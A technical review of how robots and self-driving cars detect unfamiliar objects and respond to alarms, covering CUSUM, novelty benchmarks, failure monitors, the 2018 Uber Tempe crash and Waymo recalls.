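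Another approach labels every point in the scan instead of drawing boxes around objects. Each point gets a score, so an object can't be missed for lack of a box, although its points can still get the wrong label. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an armchair in the road that an ordinary model labelled as road surface, a mistake as dangerous for a planner as ignoring the chair.

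One method creates training examples by raising irregular patches of the road in real scans, producing bumps of many shapes that belong to no particular class. It also corrects a bias in the scores against rare classes such as bicycles, which arises because roads and buildings supply most of the points. On a test set of real road hazards, average precision over individual points reached 61.3%, more than ten times the previous best. An agent would still have to group the flagged points into objects before steering round them.

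## Combining evidence over time and across monitors

A robot crossing a kitchen photographs the same object dozens of times, so it doesn't have to judge whether the object is unknown using only one confidence score. It can wait for more frames and check whether its other expectations about the world still hold. Either kind of evidence removes false alarms only if its errors differ from those of the first score.

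### Several flags in a row

The simplest rule raises an alarm after several flagged frames in a row. If a recogniser flags a known object in 5% of frames and the errors are independent, the chance that it flags three given frames is 0.05³, or about 0.01%.

Frames of the same object are seldom independent, though. A bottle that scores low because it stands in shadow will probably score low in the next two frames as well. If the same odd view causes all three flags, the false-alarm rate stays near 5%. In an intermediate case, 4% of known objects might look odd in every frame, while the recogniser flags the rest at random in 1% of frames. The rate per frame is again about 5%, and the three-frame rule lowers it only to 4%.

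Waiting also delays detection. If p is the chance of a flag in each frame, the average wait for k flags in a row is

(p^(−k) − 1) / (1 − p) frames.

For an unknown object that the recogniser flags in 60% of frames, requiring three consecutive flags instead of one raises the average detection time from 1.7 frames to 9.1. For a known object that it wrongly flags in 5% of frames, with independent errors, the average time to a false alarm rises from 20 frames to 8,420.

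The agent also has to know that the flags belong to the same object. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) links an object's outlines from frame to frame by how much they overlap, using only past frames. It notes that one earlier tracker also needs future frames, which a moving agent doesn't have. Tracking by position can keep an object's history when its label changes. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed.

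Some scores suit a run rule much better than others. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) measured consistency by taking the pixels that belonged to an obstacle throughout a run of frames and computing the share that a method marked in every frame. It combined this with the same share for the background in a harmonic mean, so that a method could not score well by marking everything. On one set of German road scenes, top-class probability and maximum logit had almost the same AUROC for single pixels, 97.0% and 96.9%, but their consistency was 13% and 60%. The energy score had an AUROC of 95.2% and a consistency of 0%, which suggests that consistency also depends heavily on where the threshold lies.

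Models that process several frames together did not always outperform methods that score one frame at a time. On a second set of scenes, the most consistent video model reached 54%, compared with 52% for maximum logit applied to single frames. Three other video models reached only 25% to 35%.

### The cumulative-sum test

Under a run rule, one unflagged frame cancels all the flags before it. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

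S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + s_t − k).

Here s_t is the suspicion score of frame t, and k is an allowance between the average scores of known and unknown objects. The agent raises an alarm when the total S_t reaches a threshold h. The total tends to fall back to zero while the object is known and to climb if it is unknown. *Fundamental Limits Of Quickest Change-point Detection With Continuous-Variable Quantum States* (2025) describes the test as particularly sensitive to small but persistent shifts, which a threshold on single frames would miss.

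Suppose a flagged frame scores 4, an unflagged one scores 0, and k is 1. Each flagged frame then adds 3 to the total, and each unflagged one subtracts 1. The table compares this test with the run rule, using the same flag rates of 5% and 60% and assuming independent frames.

| Rule | Average frames to a false alarm | Average frames to detect an unknown object |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 20 | 1.7 |
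| Three flags in a row | 8,420 | 9.1 |
| CUSUM, h = 9 | 5,140 | 6.4 |
| CUSUM, h = 10 | 14,900 | 7.4 |

With h = 10, the test is faster than three flags in a row and also raises fewer false alarms. A higher h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower, but the exchange is favourable. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the test to errors in language models' output, gives the approximate delay as

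ln(R) / D,

where R is the average time to a false alarm and D is the average evidence per frame once the change has happened. In the example D is about 1.14, so making false alarms ten times rarer costs about two more frames.

This formula describes the best case, in which s_t − k is the logarithm of how many times more likely the frame is for an unknown object than for a known one. *Quickest change detection for UAV-based sensing* (2025) cites a proof that the test with this score has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average time to a false alarm. But an agent's designer can measure in advance only how likely frames are for known objects. Guessing how likely they are for unknown objects still gives a working test, though usually a slower one.

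CUSUM doesn't solve the problem of repeated errors. If a bottle stays in shadow and is flagged in every frame, the total reaches 12 after four frames and triggers the alarm.

Recent work adapts the test to systems with several sensors or modes of operation. *Score-Based Quickest Change Detection and Fault Identification for Multi-Stream Signals* (2025) keeps a separate total for each camera, so the total that triggers the alarm shows which camera recorded the anomaly. A robot could similarly keep one total per tracked object. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) varies the threshold with the system's mode, and reports shorter detection delays than a single threshold gives, with the same or lower false-alarm rates. The method resets its totals to zero after each alarm so that it can detect another unfamiliar episode on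 the same drive.

### Trials with an unannounced change

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) tested whole agents on this trade-off between early and late alarms. Holder and colleagues report that the programme kept the ten teams that designed agents separate from the six that evaluated them, so that nobody could build an agent around the novelties in the test. As in the 2021 Angry Birds competition, each trial switches without notice from ordinary games to novel ones, and an alarm before the switch spoils the trial.

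The two measures of detection are the share of *correctly detected trials* and the *detection delay*, the average number of novel games the agent needs to detect the novelty in those trials.

Pinto, Renz and colleagues explain in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* why the usual measures are unsuitable. Balanced accuracy gives 50% both to an agent that never raises an alarm and to one that always does, although neither has detected anything. Counting false alarms is no better, because an agent that reports a change too early cannot know how many ordinary games remained.

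They describe their measures as independent of the number of ordinary games, which is true of the formulas, but the results an agent can expect still depend on that number. An agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm per game has a 95% chance of getting through five ordinary games without one, and a 67% chance of getting through 40.

The scoring can also reward false alarms. In *OpenMIND*, Musliner, Pelican and colleagues report that removing a semi-random detector from their Angry Birds agent reduced both false alarms and the number of correctly detected trials. They concluded that false positives were beneficial in an evaluation where novelty was so common.

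*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), an Angry Birds test with the same kind of trial, shows how large this effect can be. It combines eight novelties with five physical tasks, such as rolling an object into a pig. Each agent played 40 trials per combination, each with 1 to 40 ordinary levels followed by 40 novel ones. The agents in the table monitored their pass rate for changes, and their figures are averages over the five tasks.

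| Player | Correctly detected trials | Detection delay (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 1.07 |
| Datalab | 45% | 8.1 |
| Eagle's Wing | 45% | 10.0 |
| Pig Shooter | 15% | 5.3 |
| Random shots | 28% | 16.7 |

If every number of ordinary levels from 1 to 40 was equally likely, an agent that ignored the game and raised an alarm at random in 3% of levels would correctly detect novelty in about 40% of trials. Datalab's 45% is hardly better, but Datalab is faster, since the random agent would take about 16 novel levels to detect the change.

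The 47 people had an easier test in one respect. Their trials had at most four ordinary levels, which gave them few chances to raise a false alarm, and only four novel ones, so their delay could not exceed four. Still, a delay of 1.07 means they nearly always noticed the change in the first novel level.

One of the novelties was a pig or block in a new colour. People detected it in every trial, after 1.03 levels on average. Datalab detected it in 65% of trials and needed 7.9 levels, because it did not check appearance and could only detect changes in its results. A working confidence threshold would be most useful for this kind of novelty. People did worst when an upward air current became stronger, which nobody can see until an object flies through it. They detected that change in 90% of trials, after 1.19 levels.

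### Objects that appear in only a few frames

A new object may be out of view for most of an episode. In the Minecraft task, Feeney and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the images from a typical novel episode show the new object. In the test episodes, the object filled at least 1% of the picture in only 17% of images.

Each episode's score was the highest suspicion score among its images. This allows a brief glimpse of an unknown object to raise the alarm even when most images are ordinary, but any ordinary image can also cause a false alarm. With 50 independent images per episode, keeping false alarms to 5% of episodes would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per image. CUSUM may be a reasonable compromise, since its running total can climb while the object is in view and returns to zero during long ordinary stretches.

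Feeney and colleagues also combined images with the game's symbolic records, which list facts such as positions and materials. They hid the names of new objects and used only novelties that affected play. One detector scored images by how badly a network reconstructed them. Another predicted the next record from the previous five and scored the error. Each had an AUROC of about 82% on whole episodes, and summing their scores raised it to 85%.

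With thresholds set so that 95% of alarms were correct, the image detector caught 66% of novel episodes after an average of 14.4 images. The combination caught 75% after 12.7 images. It also wrongly flagged 22% of ordinary episodes, and 95% of its alarms were still correct only because most test episodes were novel. If one episode in 100 contained a novelty, about 3% of the combination's alarms would be correct.

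### Unexpected outcomes and unlikely records

Other monitors can detect an unknown object that the recogniser labels with high confidence. OpenMIND treats three events as signs of novelty: it encounters an item it doesn't recognise, it fails to find a plan, or a step of its plan doesn't work. If a recogniser labels a barren tree as a rubber tree, the failed attempt to tap it may be the first usable evidence of novelty.

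The designer has to decide how to combine alarms from different monitors. Suppose two monitors each flag 5% of ordinary cases and 80% of novel ones, and their errors are independent. Accepting an alarm from either one catches 96% of novel cases but also flags 9.8% of ordinary ones. Requiring both flags only 0.25% of ordinary cases but catches just 64% of novel ones. HYDRA uses the first policy, accepting a single low-confidence object as sufficient.

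*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, which predicts when a robot that learned from demonstrations will fail at its task. FIPER needs no examples of failures, and it raises an alarm only when two monitors both flag a problem. The first monitor uses *random network distillation*, which trains one network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network with random weights, using only observations from successful runs. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar observations, so the gap between the two outputs measures how unfamiliar an observation is. The second monitor samples many possible next actions and measures their entropy, which is high when the actions are scattered rather than clustered around a few options.

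FIPER sums each of two scores over a short sliding window and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. The thresholds change during the task because both scores vary a lot even in a successful run. Requiring both alarms can never give more false alarms than either monitor alone, even if their errors are related. In five simulated and real environments, the combination predicted failures more accurately and earlier than existing methods.

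FIPER is not meant to find unknown objects, and it is designed to raise no alarm in unfamiliar scenes where the robot still acts with certainty. If a robot confidently grasped a vase as though it were a bottle, the second monitor could stay below its threshold and block a correct alarm from the first.

Thresholds in robot tests can also be based on very little data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sums a score over a whole run and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal runs. It uses 50 normal runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real one. With ten runs, even a threshold at the highest observed score would give false alarms in about 9% of new normal runs on average.

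OTACON, which came out of SAIL-ON, looks for records that have become less likely. Holder, Eaves and colleagues, in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, tested it on a system that infers what a resident is doing from motion, door, light and temperature sensors. OTACON learns a joint probability model of ordinary records and computes the *surprisal* of each new one:

−log p(x).

A record with a probability of one in 1,000 has a surprisal of 6.9, and a one-in-a-million record has a surprisal of 13.8. OTACON passes the surprisals to a change-point detector, which tests for a lasting change in their distribution, so a single strange record isn't enough for an alarm.

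Each trial covered 200 days, and a novelty began between days 30 and 50. The table averages over eight kinds of novelty, with 90 trials of each. One of the two comparison methods monitors the classifier's errors, and the other monitors each input feature separately.

| Method | Correctly detected trials | Trials spoiled by an early alarm |
|---|---|---|
| OTACON | 59% | 3% |
| Drift in classifier errors | 12% | 87% |
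| Drift in separate features | 49% | 51% |

Both comparison methods did even worse before Holder, Eaves and colleagues tuned their settings. The feature test correctly detected more trials than OTACON for four of the eight novelties, but it spoiled about half of all trials.

OTACON's results depended on the kind of change. It correctly detected visitors in 91% of trials, after less than a day on average. When the evaluators switched off all the sensors in one room, it correctly detected the change in 17% of trials, after 95 days. Holder, Eaves and colleagues explain that this change hardly affected the system's accuracy, so there was little need to detect it. That reasoning is fair for a change that stays harmless, but an unknown object can start to cause harm when the agent touches it.

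### Learned error rates for each category

The rules so far treat a flag or a label as equally strong evidence whatever the category. Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Learning a metacognition for object perception*, built MetaGen, a model that learns how often a detector misses each category and how often it reports one that isn't there. If M_c is the miss rate for category c and F_c is the false-report rate, the chance that one frame contains a report of c is

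1 − M_c if the object is present, and F_c if it is absent.

Suppose a household robot's detector reports a bottle in four of ten frames and a can in four of ten frames. A majority vote would reject both objects. If the detector reports a bottle in 90% of frames when one is present and 30% when none is, four reports in ten frames are about 1,450 times more likely without a bottle. But if the rates for cans are 40% and 2%, the same number of reports is about 8,400 times more likely with a can present.

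MetaGen learns these rates without anyone labelling the scenes. It assumes that objects don't appear or vanish between views of one scene, so a report that comes and goes must reflect a detector error. It estimates the error rates and the scenes' contents together.

Berke and colleagues tested MetaGen on 35,000 simulated detectors, each processing 75 scenes with 5 to 15 views per scene. MetaGen inferred the correct set of objects in 85.6% of scenes, compared with 80.3% for a majority vote. A version with fixed average error rates reached 80.7%, so nearly all the gain came from learning the rates. The advantage was largest for noisy detectors. At one noise level, MetaGen reached 58.9%, compared with 19.2% for the vote.

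The simulated errors were independent from frame to frame, which favours any method that counts frames. MetaGen is also limited to known categories. If a detector labels a stapler as a can in some frames, MetaGen may correctly infer that there is no can, but it cannot output "stapler". If the detector labels a vase as a bottle in every frame, MetaGen will output "bottle".

### A new species or a fogged lens

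An alarm from any of these methods does not show what has changed. A new species requires a new class, while a fogged lens requires cleaning or a recogniser that copes with fog. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) presents Novel-SS, a benchmark that requires a system to tell such cases apart. It consists of 163,560 images from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Ordinary images show one or more animals of a single known species, in daylight, all moving or all standing. The novelties are new species, new activities, unfamiliar combinations of known species or of known activities, and new conditions (night, dawn or dusk, snow and fog).

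The baseline system, DCA-SS, computes logits for a box around each animal and derives two signals from them. The first takes the highest logit in each box and averages these over the boxes. The second averages each class's logits over the boxes and takes the highest average. The table uses invented logits for zebra and wildebeest to show how the two signals differ.

| Image | Logits in box 1 | Logits in box 2 | Average of the highest logits | Highest class average |
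|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two zebras | 10, 2 | 10, 2 | 10 | 10 |
| A zebra and a wildebeest | 10, 2 | 2, 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Two animals of a new species | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3 | 3 |

A new species lowers both signals, but a new combination lowers only the second. A third signal measures how unusual the image is in an early layer of the network, which responds more to light and texture than to objects. A logistic regression takes these signals for both species and activities and outputs a probability for each kind of novelty. DCA-SS trains this regression on labelled examples of other novelties, including three of the four test conditions, so only the fourth condition is absent from its training.

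DCA-SS decides when to raise an alarm by comparing the novelty scores of the latest 40 images with those of the first 300. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Tematelewo set the alarm to go off in 10% of simulated trials without novelty. In the nine test trials, it detected the change in seven, missed the unfamiliar combination of activities in another, and gave a false alarm in the one trial that had no novelty.

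Testing groups of images might reveal changes that are hard to see in a single image. For single images, the AUROC was 100% at night, 83% for new species and only 56% in fog, yet the alarm also went off in fog. The fog result may be partly luck, which is hard to rule out with one trial per condition. Judging by the number of labels DCA-SS requested, the alarm in fog came sooner than in any other trial, within about ten images of the change, when most of the 40 images in the window were still ordinary.

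Characterising the novelty has so far been less useful than the examples of new species and fog suggest. Holder and colleagues report that SAIL-ON's teams developed ways for agents to characterise what had changed, but that doing so did not significantly improve how well the agents adapted.

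## What the agent does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if it changes what the agent does next, and the right threshold depends on what that is. Suppose a response costs c every time, and prevents damage worth H if the object really is unknown. On average it pays off when the chance q that the object is unknown satisfies

q > c / H.

The table applies this to the household robot, using invented costs. In this example, treating an unknown object as a known one causes £10 of damage on average.

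| Response | Cost each time | Chance of an unknown object that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Take a second photograph | 1p | 0.1% |
| Steer round the object | 10p | 1% |
| Push it gently and watch how it moves | 50p | 5% |
| Ask the owner | £2 | 20% |

Only about 0.2% of the monitor's alarms in the earlier example were correct, which would justify taking a second photograph but none of the other actions in the table. A designer could therefore give the robot several thresholds. For example, it might take a second photograph of any object that scores below 0.95, and ask the owner only if the object still scores below 0.50.

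The formula assumes the response always works. But a second photograph of a vase shaped like a bottle, for example, may well get the same wrong label. If a response prevents the damage only half the time, the minimum chance needed to justify it doubles.

### Probing an object

Mohan and colleagues describe how HYDRA investigates unknown objects by acting on them. In Science Birds, the agent shoots a bird at the object, and in Minecraft, it picks the object up. A false alarm wastes a bird that could have killed a pig in Science Birds, or a few steps in Minecraft, and a new level soon begins.

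Probing an object can reveal properties that images don't show, such as weight, but it can also cause the harm the alarm was meant to prevent. An agent following HYDRA's rule would have lost 10,000 points by checking the egg-shaped object in the 2021 Angry Birds competition. A kitchen robot could break a vase by pushing it to find out what it is.

Only HYDRA's two slower monitors can lead it to change its model of Science Birds; an unknown object alone cannot. When they do, the agent searches for a set of small changes to the model, such as adding a fixed amount to the value for gravity. For each candidate set, it simulates its recorded plan again and measures how far the result is from what happened. The search stops when the mismatch falls below the alarm threshold. Relying on the slower monitors makes sense because a low confidence score suggests that something is new but doesn't show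 how it behaves.

### Rovers that look for novelty

Exploration robots have a reason to approach unfamiliar objects. Howard, Barrett and Kunze, in *Don’t Blindly Trust Your CNN*, describe a detector for a European project on Mars exploration and nuclear decommissioning. It has one small network per known class and three checks for novelty:

- how badly a network trained on ordinary images reconstructs the object
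- how far the object's features lie from those of the training images
- whether the confidences for the different classes fit the pattern seen in training.

The score for an extra "novel" class is a weighted sum of the three. Howard and colleagues count a "novel" label as correct if the object belongs to an unknown class, or if the recogniser would otherwise have misnamed a known object.

| Images | "Novel" labels that were correct | Such cases that the system caught |
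|---|---|---|
| Desert, from rover trials | 58% | 50% |
| Nuclear decommissioning | 66% | 5% |
| Mars, from the Curiosity rover | 47% | 22% |

Howard and colleagues would rather have few false alarms than few misses, because a rover that pursues a false alarm may waste time and energy. At these rates, between a third and a half of its detours would still lead to something the recogniser had already named correctly. A miss could mean a lost discovery for a Mars rover or an overlooked hazard at a nuclear site, where the system missed 95% of cases. In one example image, it failed to flag a person, who belonged to none of its known classes.

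This is only indirect evidence about field use. The project's images came from places where rovers were being tested, but the experiments ran on a desktop computer, which took about five seconds for most images.

### Naming the object with a second model

A robot can also pass an unfamiliar object to a model with a much larger vocabulary. Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter built such a system, AnomNOVIC, for a robot with a humanoid upper body that works at a table (*Identifying the Unknown*, 2026).

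AnomNOVIC first detects anything that does not belong on the table. Its designers took 7,500 photographs of the workspace without the objects to be found, pasted pictures of other objects into them, and trained a network to recover the original photographs. When a real object lies on the table, the network's output shows bare table in its place, so comparing the output with the camera image reveals where the object is. The network also produces a map of likely anomalies, and the system merges the two results into boxes. A second model, NOVIC, names the contents of each box, choosing from about 43,000 nouns.

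This design needs no confidence threshold to separate known from unknown classes, because NOVIC tries to name every object it receives. It also avoids training a detector to treat unlabelled objects as background.

Allgeuer and colleagues tested it on 38 images containing 48 unusual objects, such as a karabiner and an audio amplifier. The best version was 82.6% accurate at finding and naming objects, compared with 14.2% for YOLOE, the only other detector they tested that works without a list of words.

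Finding the objects was easier than naming them. On 585 images of more ordinary items, average precision was 91.2% when only the boxes were scored, but at most 49.8% when the names also had to be right. A list of possible names raised the second figure to 66.7%.

The basic version takes about half a second per image, so a false alarm wastes little time. A wrong name is more serious, because the planner may act on it as it would on the recogniser's original mistake. Even a correct name helps only if the agent has information about objects of that kind. The robot's planner is a large language model, which can supply some of this information, but the tests measured only boxes and names, not whether the robot handled the objects properly.

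The method also requires prior knowledge of how the surroundings look without unfamiliar objects. Allgeuer and colleagues showed that it could work with a moving camera inside an aircraft fuselage, after training on images of that interior. A public road changes too much for this to be practical.

### Asking people and retraining the monitor

A person can often identify an object that neither model can, and the answer can improve later decisions. *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop* (Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi, 2023) studies a fleet of agents that send their decisions to human annotators. For each detected object, an annotator only confirms or rejects the agent's label of known or unknown, without naming the object or drawing a box around it.

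Their method, ICONP, uses these answers to train a small network on the object detector's features. The detector itself stays the same, so its performance on known classes does not change. The small network turns each object i into a vector, and training minimises the average of

ℓ_i = −(1/|P_i|) Σ_(p in P_i) log( e^(s_ip/τ) / Σ_(j≠i) e^(s_ij/τ) ),

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between the vectors of objects i and j, and τ is a constant. P_i contains the other known objects if i is known, and the other unknown ones if i is unknown. The loss is small when each object is more similar to its own group than to the other group. A final layer turns the vector into a score between 0 and 1. To avoid forgetting earlier lessons, the method stores the features of old examples and trains on them again along with the new ones.

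Caldarella and colleagues ran five training sessions, each with different unknown classes, and tested the monitor on classes that had appeared in none of them. With a detector trained on everyday photographs and tested on COCO, FPR95 fell from 40.4% after the first session to 25.0% after the last. In a larger test on OpenImages, it fell from 65.6% to 41.5%. The maximum logit, which uses no feedback, had an FPR95 of 93.8% in that test, so the first batch of labels helped more than the later ones.

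The choice of training loss mattered too. In the larger test, an ordinary yes-or-no classifier with the same labels improved only from 64.9% to 50.2%.

The same study adds to the doubts about VOS. VOS again did much better than top-class probability on the usual benchmark, but both methods had an FPR95 of about 82% when the known and unknown objects all came from COCO and the detector was trained on a different dataset.

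False alarms are somewhat useful here, because each one becomes a labelled example of a known object that looked suspicious. But annotators have to check accepted objects too, as they do when thresholds are adjusted from human labels. The method is also slow to start where unknown objects are rare, because the first session needs labelled examples from the place where the agent will work. The retrained monitor does not learn the names of new objects, and an answer that arrives a week later is too late for a car already approaching the object.

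### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the car's software had labelled her. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown.

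| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
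| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label, such as following the lane. It discarded the earlier positions whenever the label changed, so although it tracked a woman walking steadily across the road for several seconds, it kept treating her as something that had just appeared. It could have predicted that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from the movements of someone it had kept labelling as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

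The car could represent an object as unknown and did so repeatedly, but it failed in how it responded. The software assigned "other" objects no goal, assumed they were stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. This default was dangerous when an object was about to enter the lane.

When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. But the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. She had been looking down until about a second before the crash, while her phone streamed a television programme. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the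 pedestrian at 39 mph.

Besides the delay before braking, the software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If it could not avoid a collision within those limits, it was designed to slow down gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, as hard as these limits allowed. But when it first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, it was about 48 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres. If it had slowed at a gentle 2 m/s² from the first "other" label, it would have come almost to a standstill before reaching her. The calculation leaves out any delay in the brakes.

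Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. But responding gently to an early, doubtful alarm can do much less harm than responding violently to a late, certain one. The drawback is that the car would also slow down for many harmless unknown objects near the road. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's past positions when its label changes, and brakes as hard as allowed even when that can only make a crash less severe.

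### Driverless-car recalls in 2025 and 2026

For more recent recalls, it is hard to tell from public records whether a recognition error caused an incident. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, files a report with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, for each recall, but often leaves the space for the cause empty.

The recall closest to the problem of unknown objects concerned barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* describes collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which caused injuries. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers*, the recall covered 1,212 cars and followed an investigation that cited 16 reports of collisions with stationary and semi-stationary objects. The NHTSA report gives the cause only as "NR", so it does not show whether the cars failed to detect a thin chain, misnamed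 it, or detected it and planned badly.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Recognition was not the main problem, but Waymo gave no cause. Its interim remedy kept cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, which avoids the decision without improving how the car makes it. Slowing down is a sensible first response to a doubtful object, but the agent also needs a rule for when to stop.

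Waymo mentioned recognition failures in a recall over freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in which cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, so the report does not separate these causes for the Bay Area events.

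To address the problem with construction zones, Waymo updated the software to recognise them better and to slow the car when it detects that it *may* be in one. It also made more help available from remote staff if a car enters a zone. Slowing down early causes little disruption if the alarm is false, and the Tempe car lacked this kind of response.

The problem continued after the fix. In November 2026, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* lists the state's reasons, including three cars that drove into construction zones and one that tried to pass a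 police car holding back traffic. It also mentions a report that the recalls covered only 3,871 vehicles.

A detector for unknown objects would probably not have helped in many of these cases. Cones, police officers and closure signs are familiar types of object, and a recogniser could name them all with high confidence while the planner misinterpreted the combination. The same is true of school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then moved off before the bus had retracted its stop arm. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the regulator was asking whether that recall had worked.

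### Predicting failure instead of novelty

These cases support the broader objection that an agent needs to detect when it is about to fail, whether or not anything is new. A harmless new object may need no response, but missing a pedestrian half hidden by a parked car is dangerous, even though pedestrians and cars are both familiar.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor on this principle to predict whether an object detector has missed any person in an image. They ran the detector on about 64,000 COCO photographs of people and labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector missed or wrongly boxed at least one person. They used 90% of these photographs to train the monitor and the rest to set its threshold.

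The monitor compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model. Two small networks convert the two sets of features into vectors u and v of 64 numbers each, and the safety score is their cosine similarity:

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Training makes the two vectors point in similar directions for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones. Two random vectors with this many entries are usually close to perpendicular, so strange inputs that scramble either set of features should tend to produce a low score and trigger an alarm.

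Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly rejected 5% of safe images. They then measured the share of people whom the detector found in the accepted images. The last column of the table averages six collections with altered appearance: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather.

| Monitor | People found, ordinary photographs | People found, altered images |
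|---|---|---|
| None (all images accepted) | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| Classifier trained on DINO features | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the result supports the objection. Nearest neighbours and ViM, which detect unfamiliar features, hardly helped, because the detector was missing people in scenes much like its training images. The comparison somewhat favours the new monitor, because it was trained on labelled failures and those two methods were not. But the DINO classifier was trained on the same labels and still did much worse than the monitor.

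The figures leave out people in rejected images. The monitor does not find them, so the agent still has to slow down, hand over control to a person or do something else that is safe without knowing where those people are. The agent also has to run a second large network on each image it checks, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave the resulting delay to future work.

The advantage nearly disappeared on altered images, where the detector missed about two-thirds of people even in images the monitor had accepted. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for both ordinary and altered images, but the paper's results contradict this. Bad weather, the condition most relevant to a car, was less of a problem, and the monitor raised the share of people found in it from 66.1% to 71.4%.

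The threshold may be part of the problem. The monitor still ranked altered images fairly well, with an AUROC of 80.3% for separating safe from unsafe ones, but its threshold came from ordinary photographs. An agent that moves to new conditions would need to set the threshold again, just as it would with a confidence threshold.

A failure monitor also needs a list of the failures that matter. This one was trained only on missed people, so a sofa lying in the road would not make an image unsafe by its definition, even if the detector missed it. Adding more classes would help with known dangers, but designers cannot collect labelled failures for objects that nobody has thought of. For those, an agent still needs a measure of unfamiliarity, and a response that causes little disruption when the alarm is false.

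Safety standards are another reason to include such monitors. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that accuracy on a test set cannot provide the evidence expected at Safety Integrity Level 4, the strictest category in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. They say a system also needs mechanisms to detect and control unsafe behaviour while it is running. Their monitor would be only one part of such a system, since the detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the ordinary photographs the monitor accepted.
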